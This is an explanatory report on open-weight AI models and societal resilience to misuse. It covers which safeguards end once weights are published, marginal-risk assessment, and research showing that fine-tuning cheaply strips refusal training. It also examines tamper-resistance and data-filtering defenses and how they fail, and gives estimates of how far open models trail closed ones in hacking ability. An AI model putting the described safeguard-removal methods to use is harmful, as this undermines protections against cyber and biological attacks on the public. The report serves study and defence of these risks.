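# Open-weight frontier AI models and societal resilience to their misuse

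## What open weights are and which controls end when they are published

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence system whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Most of the models discussed here are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Once a developer has put the parameters on a public site such as Hugging Face, it can no longer see who uses the model, block a particular user or withdraw the model. This loss of control matters because the strongest models can find flaws in software and answer hard questions in biology, which may help people who want to break into computers or start an outbreak. Nearly all the measures that AI companies rely on against such misuse depend on the company running the model itself.

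### Weights, fine-tuning and degrees of openness

A language model's parameters, usually called weights, are the numbers that training produces. The model converts text into numbers, combines them with its weights layer after layer, and calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights until these predictions fit an enormous body of writing. The finished weights contain what the model has learnt, so anyone with the weights file and enough computing power can run the model. The file can be very large. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in November 2026, has about 2.8 trillion weights, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

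A closed model is one that users can reach only through a service run by its developer or a licensed host. They send a request over the internet, the service's computers run the model, and only the answer comes back.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of chosen examples. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, and anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model again for their own purposes. For example, PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reported that the finance company Ramp and the accountancy firm EY are tuning Nvidia's open models for financial documents. Fine-tuning costs little compared with the original training. Methods that train only a small number of parameters can take a few hours on a single high-end graphics processor, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight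 AI” Means*.

Most of these models are not fully open source, although people often call them that. Open-source software comes with its source code, which programmers can read to see how the program works, repair it and rebuild it. Weights don't give programmers this view, and rebuilding a model would also take its training data and training code. Many releases leave these out, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Licences also vary. Moonshot AI lets anyone use, change and redistribute K3.1 Pro, but a company that sells access to it and takes in more than $20 million a year must first sign an agreement. These differences matter little for misuse, because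 an attacker needs only the weights and will ignore the licence.

### What happens to each control

A model-level safeguard is a measure that acts on the model or on access to it. A closed model usually has several, described below in roughly the order a user meets them.

Identity checks are the first control that, in practice, ends when weights are published. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 to general customers and as Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme. A developer of open weights can also require people to fill in a form before downloading, but this check stops working once someone who passes it shares the file. Meta intended LLaMA 1 for approved researchers in early 2023, but copies soon spread well beyond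 them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites the episode to show how hard such restrictions are to enforce.

Input and output classifiers are programs that check requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user, and block any that look dangerous. They run alongside the model on the host's computers and are not part of the weights. A developer can publish a classifier with the model, and a careful company may well install it, but someone intent on misuse will leave it out. Publishing the weights therefore also ends this control for anyone who intends misuse.

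Refusal training is different because its effect is in the weights. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples in which it declines dangerous requests, and the model still tends to decline them after publication. But a user with the weights can remove this tendency with further fine-tuning. NTIA's *Public Safety*, a chapter of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, cites a 2023 experiment that did this to a chat version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 while keeping its performance. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 family would have cost around $6 million at early 2024 cloud prices. Closed models share part of this weakness. Users trick them with cleverly worded requests, and some developers let customers fine-tune through the service, although the developer can then inspect what customers send and add safety examples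 to the fine-tuning.

Data that a developer leaves out of training is also absent from the published model, unless someone later trains it back in. Moonshot AI removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training for this reason. According to company figures reported by Metro Libre, the released model still solved 81% of the problems in an in-house security test, a modest reduction from the unrestricted version's 90.5%.

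Usage logs let a company spot patterns of misuse that no single request reveals, and the company can then ban the accounts involved. A developer loses both controls over a model when it publishes the weights. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish three places where a published model can run: the user's own computers, rented general-purpose cloud machines, and companies that host ready-made models. By default, the developer doesn't see the requests in any of them. A company that hosts models knows which ones it serves and could keep logs and close accounts, perhaps by arrangement with the developer, but a banned user can move to another host or a private machine.

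Once a model's weights are published, its developer can no longer make users adopt corrections. When the developer of a closed model finds a weakness, it changes the model or the filters, and every user gets the new version at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish an improved version, but saved copies of the old one keep working. The developer also cannot withdraw the model. When Anthropic retired two closed Claude models in June 2026, every application built on them had to switch to another model or stop working, as AI Central noted. A downloaded model would have kept running. A developer can ask the download site to remove a file, but this does not affect copies already made. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Licence terms still apply on paper but are hard to enforce, and what the law can still do through hosts and distributors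 is a separate matter.

The size of the largest open models still hinders misuse, though nobody designed it as a control. Moonshot AI's earlier Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla suggests serving it on 64 or more AI processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Most users of the largest open models therefore run them through a host, which partly restores logs and bans. This protection is limited because a well-funded group can rent the machines, and smaller models, though less capable, can run on a single server or processor.

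### Who publishes weights, and why

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models of late 2026, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) includes the latter two among its picks and also lists two American models, Reflection's Beam and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super. The French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 in the same week as Moonshot AI, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. The best closed models still lead K3.1 Pro by about 11 to 12 points on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

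Users want open weights for reasons of price, privacy and control. Moonshot AI's own service charges $2 per million units of input text and $10 per million units of output for Kimi, a quarter of what Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5.2, though OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol costs the same as Kimi. With an open Nvidia model that transcribes speech, a bank can turn recorded calls into text without sending its customers' voices to anybody else. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal; both examples come from Mozilla, which campaigns for open models. The permanence that makes misuse hard to stop is an advantage to these users, because no supplier can switch their model off. But they have to secure and update it themselves,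 as Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* points out.

Researchers need weights to study how a model works inside, and to repeat an experiment after a company retires the model used in it. Kapoor and colleagues also argue that if thousands of applications depend on one model, a single flaw affects all of them, much as the Meltdown and Spectre attacks exposed most of the world's computers, which relied on a few processor designs. Open models may reduce this risk if users adapt them in different ways.

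The publishers also have commercial motives. According to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, summarised in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), Nvidia hopes to sell more chips and Alibaba hopes to draw customers to its cloud.

### Marginal risk

How much the lost controls matter depends on the release's marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools, such as closed models or web search. Kapoor and colleagues, 25 researchers from universities, companies and non-profits, divided the assessment of marginal risk into six steps based on threat modelling in computer security. Phishing, which uses emails to trick people into giving up passwords or money, is a convenient example for these steps.

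1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would proceed. Suppose a small criminal gang with poor English wants staff passwords from a firm abroad.
2. Establish the risk without open models. Gangs sent such emails long before language models existed, and can now write them with closed ones.
3. Establish the existing defences. Email services and operating systems filter out suspicious messages, whether a person or a machine wrote them.
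4. Look for evidence of marginal risk on top of that. Compared with writing by hand, the gang gains fluent and personal text at almost no cost. Compared with a closed model the gain is less clear, since a request for a persuasive note to an accounts department looks like ordinary office work and a closed model may well comply.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against whatever is new. Defenders can build better detectors with the same models, and a firm can demand a second proof of identity at login, which makes a stolen password worth less.
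6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Here they include the assumption that filters can keep up with a larger volume of better-written mail.

On this reading, open models probably make phishing more common and more polished, but most of the protection still comes from the mail system and the login page. The evidence for step four was thin in 2024. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. The one on targeted phishing neither described existing defences nor gave evidence of marginal risk. They added that an incomplete study may still be right.

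The idea of marginal risk entered US policy almost at once. In his 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded, President Biden told the Department of Commerce to report on models with widely available weights. NTIA, an agency of that department, framed the report's public-safety chapter around marginal risk. It judged that no model at the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet already did. For cyberattacks, it found the marginal risk unclear and thought that help with phishing and similar deception might be the most significant part of that risk in the near term. These judgements are about the models of early 2024 and cannot replace an assessment of 2026 models.

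Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, and the risk from faked sexual images of real people as considerable. They explicitly based the low rating on the assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. Whether that rating still applies depends largely on whether the assumption has held.

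The framework's inventors acknowledge that it does not weigh risks against benefits, so it cannot by itself settle whether to release a model, and that it does not help with dangers nobody has thought of. The baseline also changes, because each newly released model then counts among the existing tools. A long series of releases can therefore each add little risk but together add a great deal.

### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

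Misuse means deliberately using a model to do harm. Open weights also raise worries about accidents. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often missed the change. Such accidents are easier to prevent than misuse because the people running the system want to prevent them, as NTIA observed of security flaws that a model introduces into an application by mistake. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. It calls for different evidence and different remedies. Kapoor and colleagues left AI takeover out of their analysis because they considered it speculative.

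This report covers the misuse of open-weight models for cyberattacks and biological attacks. An attacker who has the weights will not want to keep the model's safeguards, and the developer cannot enforce them. The report therefore considers what else can protect people.

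## How well safeguards hold inside a published model

Once a model's weights are public, an attacker can leave out every safeguard except those trained into the weights. Refusal training is the most common of these and the easiest to undo. Some researchers have tried to train models to resist tampering, while others keep dangerous material out of the training data. Filtering the data has held up better in tests, at least for biology.

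### Why refusal training is shallow

A language model learns most of what it knows during pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, which covers trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Refusal training comes later, uses far fewer examples, and teaches the model to decline certain requests without removing the underlying knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the inner workings of models, describes the argument that safety fine-tuning is often just a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. If a model read a great deal of virology in pretraining, that knowledge is still in its weights after refusal training, which only changes when the model uses it. Further training can reverse that change with little effort because the model doesn't have to be taught any biology.

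*TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for measuring how well models resist tampering, cites several experiments in which researchers suppressed refusals with only a few harmful examples. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI trained the company's open model, gpt-oss, by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its scores on a test of graduate-level science. Many users don't have to do this training themselves, because people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

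Some published models have weak safeguards to begin with. NIST, the US standards institute, reported that the safeguards in Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, did not stop it from trying to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) when American and British government testers asked it to.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Researchers often measure tamper resistance by the number of fine-tuning steps a safeguard survives. In each step, the training program processes a small batch of text and adjusts the weights once. An attacker needs more computing time, and usually more data, to remove a safeguard that survives more steps.

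The best-known attempt to raise this cost is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) presented in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. During training, the program repeatedly simulates a fine-tuning attack on the model, measures how harmful the attacked model has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the attack would achieve less. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), whose title gives its verdict on TAR and a similar method, writes the goal roughly as follows:

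$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TAR}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack} \sim \mathcal{A}} \left[ \mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta)) \right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, 𝒜 for the collection of simulated attacks, and attack(θ) for the weights after one of them. The term inside the brackets is large when the attacked model is harmful. Unlike ordinary safety training, which reduces the harm a model does as released, TAR reduces the average harm it does after someone tampers with it.

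Tamirisa and colleagues tried 26 attacks on the version of TAR that restricts biological knowledge, most of them 500 training steps long. Most attacks removed older safeguards, but TAR withstood a wide range of them. It was less reliable against fine-tuning methods that train only a small number of parameters, and against some settings not covered by the attacks simulated during its training.

Later tests weakened the claim considerably. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left TAR out of its comparison because TAR was expensive and delicate to train. The paper also cited two durability studies in which TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

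Other methods have fared similarly. Casper and colleagues write that inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but that when other teams attack the same defences, the best last only several hundred training steps. (One step can cover several examples, so the figures are not directly comparable.) One likely reason is that a developer can train only against attacks it has thought of, and can't change the weights once they are published, while an attacker can keep trying different settings on a private copy until something works. Casper and colleagues suggest training against more varied attacks or applying the defence during pretraining, but they say there may be a limit to how thoroughly later training can suppress what a model has learnt.

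### Leaving dangerous material out of training

If a model never learnt something, an attacker has to teach it from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University, tested how much harder this makes tampering. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens of text each, some with material related to biological threats and some without.

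The filter worked in two stages. A keyword search first checked the pretraining documents for terms typical of such material and passed about 92% of them. A small language model then classified the remaining documents as ones to keep or remove. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing power that training took. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the search flagged, more than 8% of the total.

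O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Because the original test was easy to game (always choosing the longest answer scored 46%), they removed questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. They also ran a harder version that did not show the model a list of options, and on it the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models scored no worse on other subjects, common sense and reading comprehension, though the researchers caution that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

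The researchers then tried to add the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on biothreat-related text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this on about 300 million tokens, over ten times what the defences added after pretraining could withstand. One of those defences, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. Even fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles soon disabled it, but left the effect of filtering unchanged.

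In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much. The attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anybody who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. Casper and colleagues put the cost of such an attack at perhaps tens of dollars. Good training data may be harder to get. The question sets and document collections used in this kind of research cost more than $200,000 to make, and an attacker would need material that is actually dangerous, which takes more expertise to assemble, but nobody yet knows how much of it an attack needs.

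The experiment also used small models that were weaker than others of their size and had not been trained as chatbots. The questions tested factual knowledge, which is only part of what an attacker would need. A more skilled attacker might have done better than the researchers did.

A bigger weakness is that a user can supply the missing information later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but every defence failed when the researchers combined fine-tuning with supplied text. A person who can find the right paper can also read it without a model, so the model may add little. It could still add a lot if it is good at finding the paper or combining many papers. Human experts search their own field better than novices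 do, and models that know a field may also search it better, but according to Casper and colleagues nobody had tested this directly in large models.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models false biology, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. This did not help, and often raised the models' scores on the biothreat questions. The researchers suspect that text that merely sounded like biology helped the models guess.

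*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a finer form of filtering that removes individual tokens from the training data rather than whole documents. Filtering became more effective as the models grew, but the experiments stopped at about 7 billion parameters, far below the size of the strongest open models. The trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that the filter misses.

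*DETER* (November 2026) filters most text on an unwanted subject out of normal training and deliberately pushes the model away from learning such text. For the same loss of general ability, this combination made the subject harder to relearn than the push alone did. Without the filter, a larger model might have room to learn the subject anyway. *DETER* used ordinary medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, in models of at most about 1 billion parameters, and does not claim that the result applies to real hazards or larger models.

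### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Since some tampering will succeed, a developer also needs to know how dangerous it could make the model. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI had Wallace and colleagues attack the larger of its two versions, gpt-oss-120b. They assumed the attacker was a skilled team that could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

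They first removed the model's refusals, then trained it further in biology and hacking. For biology, they gave it a web browser and rewarded it for good answers on specialist question sets. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to retrieve hidden text.

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had placed below its "High" risk level. A model rated High in biology gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four in-house biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, the two scored about the same. In hacking, gpt-oss scored below o3 on the capture-the-flag tests, and neither model could get through any of the simulated computer networks without hints.

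Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba in biology. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable, but on most tests an existing open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field, after which OpenAI published the weights.

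This test was much more demanding than checking how often a model refuses, but it had gaps. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. They may also have understated what gpt-oss could do, because their training sets were fairly small and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and they gave the model only basic tools. OpenAI also set the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the decision itself. The result reflects what its researchers could do in mid-2025, and anyone who kept a copy of the weights can try again with newer methods. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might one day reach High, and called for investment in society's resilience to biological and cyber threats.

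The study also raises doubts about filtering. OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved several biology datasets. Yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. *Deep Ignorance* may have reached a different result because it filtered more thoroughly. If the same facts appear in many documents, removing half the documents leaves most of the facts. But OpenAI did not publish enough detail about its filter for anyone to check this explanation.

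Few other developers have reported anything comparable. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for ten widely downloaded families of open models from 2025. The developers of six mentioned selecting training data for safety, if only in a sentence or two. None of the ten developers mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only the gpt-oss documentation reported tests of deliberate tampering. Some developers may have done such work without describing it.

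### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the difficulty of filtering out hacking

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a rare case of a developer deliberately reducing a leading open model's hacking ability and publishing a figure for the effect. The company announced the model on 23 October 2026 and promised the full weights by 4 November. The News' *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported that Moonshot had removed security content and exercises in finding software flaws from two of the later phases of training, but had kept the general programming material.

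The released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81.0% of the tasks in Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for the unrestricted version, according to Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The released model failed about twice as often but still solved nearly nine-tenths as many tasks. Even with some hacking skills removed, it solved more than twice as many as the earlier Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which was already public, solved 85.7%.

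The DeepSeek score offers the best defence of Moonshot's removals. The company said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would push the limits of hacking ability, and on these figures the removals took K3.1 Pro from about five points above DeepSeek's model to about five points below it. That is some reduction in marginal risk, though it matters less to a company whose software either model can break into.

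All these figures come from Moonshot. The test is unpublished, and nobody had independently verified the results when the company announced them, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell how hard the tasks are, or whether a gap of 9.5 points would matter much in a real attack. Press reports of the launch also don't mention any test of whether fine-tuning can restore the lost ability, which is the test that matters most for a published model.

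There is reason to expect that fine-tuning can recover Kimi K3.1 Pro's security knowledge. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training on top, so whatever K3 learnt about security in its original pretraining is presumably still there. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered all of their training data. Fine-tuning a model the size of K3.1 Pro takes a lot of hardware, though, so the attempt would cost far more than it did with their small models.

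Even a thorough filter would probably work less well for hacking than for biology. The biological knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues wanted to remove consists largely of specific facts, which a model learns from a small and fairly recognisable part of its training data. A model can do without them and still write code, summarise contracts or explain how cells divide. (Filtering a language model does nothing about specialised biological models, which are a separate problem.)

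Finding and exploiting a software flaw takes much the same skills as ordinary programming. Both require reading unfamiliar code, working out what it will do with unexpected input, running tools and trying again when something fails. Filtering the training data cannot remove the text that teaches these skills without ruining the model for programming, its main commercial use. Defenders also need to find flaws before they can repair them. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit a harmful ability so closely tied to a useful one.

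Moonshot's own results support this. If it removed the security material as thoroughly as it says, most of the jump from 33.3% to 81.0% must have come from better general programming and persistence. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues found that when gpt-oss failed at hacking tasks, the usual causes were poor time management, clumsy use of tools and stopping too early. Gaps in security knowledge played a smaller part. Developers have strong reasons to fix such faults in any model meant to write software, and fixing them will also make the model better at hacking.

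Filtering also seems to do little about general behaviour, such as producing abusive text or complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can learn this behaviour without the material the filter removed, because it does not depend on precise facts.

### Which measures British researchers favour, and what remains unsolved

In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, compare the available measures and single out two as among the most important. One is selecting the training data, which lowers the risk of a release. The other is a full-access audit, in which testers get the weights and can fine-tune the model before the developer decides whether to publish it. The institute calls its ratings best guesses, and its high opinion of data filtering isn't entirely independent,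 because it took part in *Deep Ignorance*.

The institute says attackers can undo current fine-tuning defences in minutes with dozens of examples. It still sees some use in releasing filters with a model, since they help prevent accidents and may stop unsophisticated users. It also lists withholding the weights of a high-risk system as an option.

Casper and colleagues, including several of the institute's researchers, set out 16 unsolved technical problems, grouped by stage of a model's life cycle.

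| Stage | Problems | One of the open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting training data | 3 | Can a model develop dangerous abilities from harmless text? |
| Tamper-resistant training | 3 | Can developers plant false beliefs about dangerous procedures without side effects? |
| Testing under tampering | 4 | Which attacks must a test include to reveal the worst case? |
| Releasing in stages | 3 | Can a developer keep part of a model on its own servers without users reconstructing it? |
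| Tracing published models | 3 | Can a hidden mark in the weights survive fine-tuning and compression? |

The problems in testing affect all the others, because a developer cannot tell a good safeguard from a superficial one without a reliable test. Most studies have concentrated on fine-tuning, although people can also weaken a model's safeguards by merging it with another model or cutting out weights. Exhaustive testing would be too expensive, and nobody yet knows which combinations of settings a tester can safely skip. Companies also have little commercial reason to pay for this research. Casper and colleagues still think the research is worthwhile, because several imperfect safeguards together can reduce harm, but they say it is not yet clear whether any amount of tamper resistance can seriously hinder misuse.

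## How soon a restricted capability becomes freely available

Attackers can undo most safeguards in a published model, so it matters how long a dangerous capability exists only in closed models. In recent years, the best open-weight models have matched the best closed ones within months. The delay seems somewhat longer for hacking than for general ability, though estimates vary with the tasks and the method. Defenders can use this time to prepare if they know it has started.

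### How capabilities spread

Better algorithms and cheaper computing both lower the cost of training a model to a given standard. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, while better algorithms halved the computation needed for this kind of image recognition every nine months. Together, these cut the cost by a factor of about 3.6 a year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train now would cost about $28 million in a year and $2.2 million in three. Language models may follow a different rate, but the company Mosaic claimed in 2022 that it could match OpenAI's GPT-3 for a tenth of the 2020 cost, or a factor of about 3.2 a year.

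Falling costs do not by themselves let smaller developers overtake the leaders. Pilz and colleagues explain why with a simple model, adapted from Tucker and colleagues' *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020):

$$p = f_t(i)$$

Here p is the performance of the trained model, i is the money spent on computing, and f_t describes how well developers can turn money into performance at time t. As methods and hardware improve, f_t rises. A given level of performance then costs less, so more developers can reach it (the access effect), and a given sum buys more performance (the performance effect). In the example above, a developer with $28 million can do next year what takes $100 million now. A leader that spends $100 million next year stays ahead because it gets performance that would now cost about $360 million.

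In practice, leading developers also increase their budgets faster than others and keep some methods secret, which widens their lead. The lead narrows when performance on a task nears its limit. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have scored above 99% since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer improves them much.

An attacker needs a model good enough for the attack, not the best one available. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* therefore distinguishes policies aimed at the most advanced systems from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. The most advanced systems remain expensive and few, but the cost of reaching any fixed capability falls every year.

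Deliberate release spreads capabilities much faster than falling training costs, which alone would leave small groups waiting years. One well-funded company pays for the training, and everybody else can download the result. The Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and its successor, GLM-5.3, in August. According to the model card, *GLM-5.3*, both use the same base model, and all the improvement came from post-training, the training that follows pretraining. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploiting software flaws. Z.ai wrote that this ability developed faster than it expected.

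In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to many questions, which saves much of the work of learning how to produce good answers. But a model trained this way learns only from what the answers contain, and closed models refuse many requests for help with attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation for why Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did poorly on exploits.

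Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model at once. If the thief posts the weights online, the model becomes freely available, just as it would through a deliberate release. But a government or gang may prefer to keep the weights to itself, in which case defenders may go on preparing for an attack that somebody can already carry out.

### How long the delay has been

The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The time between the two dates was the delay for that day.

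The estimated delay depends heavily on what counts as "significantly better". Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and treated an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch replaced this lenient rule with a requirement that the open model's own score be higher, the average delay rose to six months. An earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

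Epoch warns that its figure may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and because companies do not always release their strongest closed models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concluded that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also noted that private tests may exaggerate the gap if the outside companies that host open models run them badly. An index of general ability also does not measure the gap in a particular skill, such as hacking.

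The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured models' hacking ability directly in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged in difficulty from those suited to people with little security experience to those suited to experts with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months before GLM-5.2 came out. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

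AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. One of these involves 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On this network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier, and V4-Pro did worse than a weaker Claude model released seven months before it. The combined estimate of the lag was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

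AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks and considers the networks weaker evidence. Nobody defends them during the test, and a model that gets stuck may lack either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. AISI also did not try hard to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. But other testers found a similar pattern. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and found it strongest on short, well-defined tasks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking at its release but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

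In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the delay for GLM-5.3 at six to seven months on an index made up only of security tests, which overlaps with the upper end of AISI's range. All these estimates measure how long open models took to catch up with closed models they have already matched. They can't show how long open models will take to catch up next time, especially after a sudden jump in capability. AISI says its result does not predict when open models will repeat the jump it saw in April 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

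### The adaptation buffer

Toner calls the time between a capability's appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability an adaptation buffer, and argues that society should use it to build defences. Let t₀ be the date on which somebody first demonstrates a capability, and t₁ the date on which anyone can download a model that has it. The buffer is

$$B = t_1 - t_0$$

If defenders start at t₀ and need A months to protect themselves, they are exposed for

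$$E = \max(0,\ A - B)$$

months. The formula gives zero if they finish before the buffer ends.

The buffer starts on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. If we assume for now that GLM-5.3 can do everything Mythos Preview can, the buffer ends when Z.ai releases GLM-5.3's weights. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Counting to 28 August gives a buffer of 143 days, or about 4.7 months.

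| Time defenders need (A) | Exposure with a buffer of 4.7 months |
|---|---|
| 1 month | none |
| 3 months | none |
| 6 months | 1.3 months |
| 12 months | 7.3 months |
| 24 months | 19.3 months |

These values of A are only illustrations. A company that runs its own website and can update it overnight may need a month, while a hospital with old equipment that nobody can update may need years. The formula also assumes that everyone starts at once. An organisation that needs three months but starts three months late finishes after six months, so it is exposed for 1.3 months instead of not at all. Toner would count from when people can clearly forecast a capability, which may be well before anyone demonstrates it and would give defenders more time. By comparison, Z.ai's pause added only about two weeks.

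### Whether GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview

The calculation assumes that the two models are equivalent, but the published tests suggest that they are not. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert has claimed that GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold. Whether he is right depends partly on which hacking skill is meant. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw in a program from writing an exploit for it. An attacker usually needs to do both.

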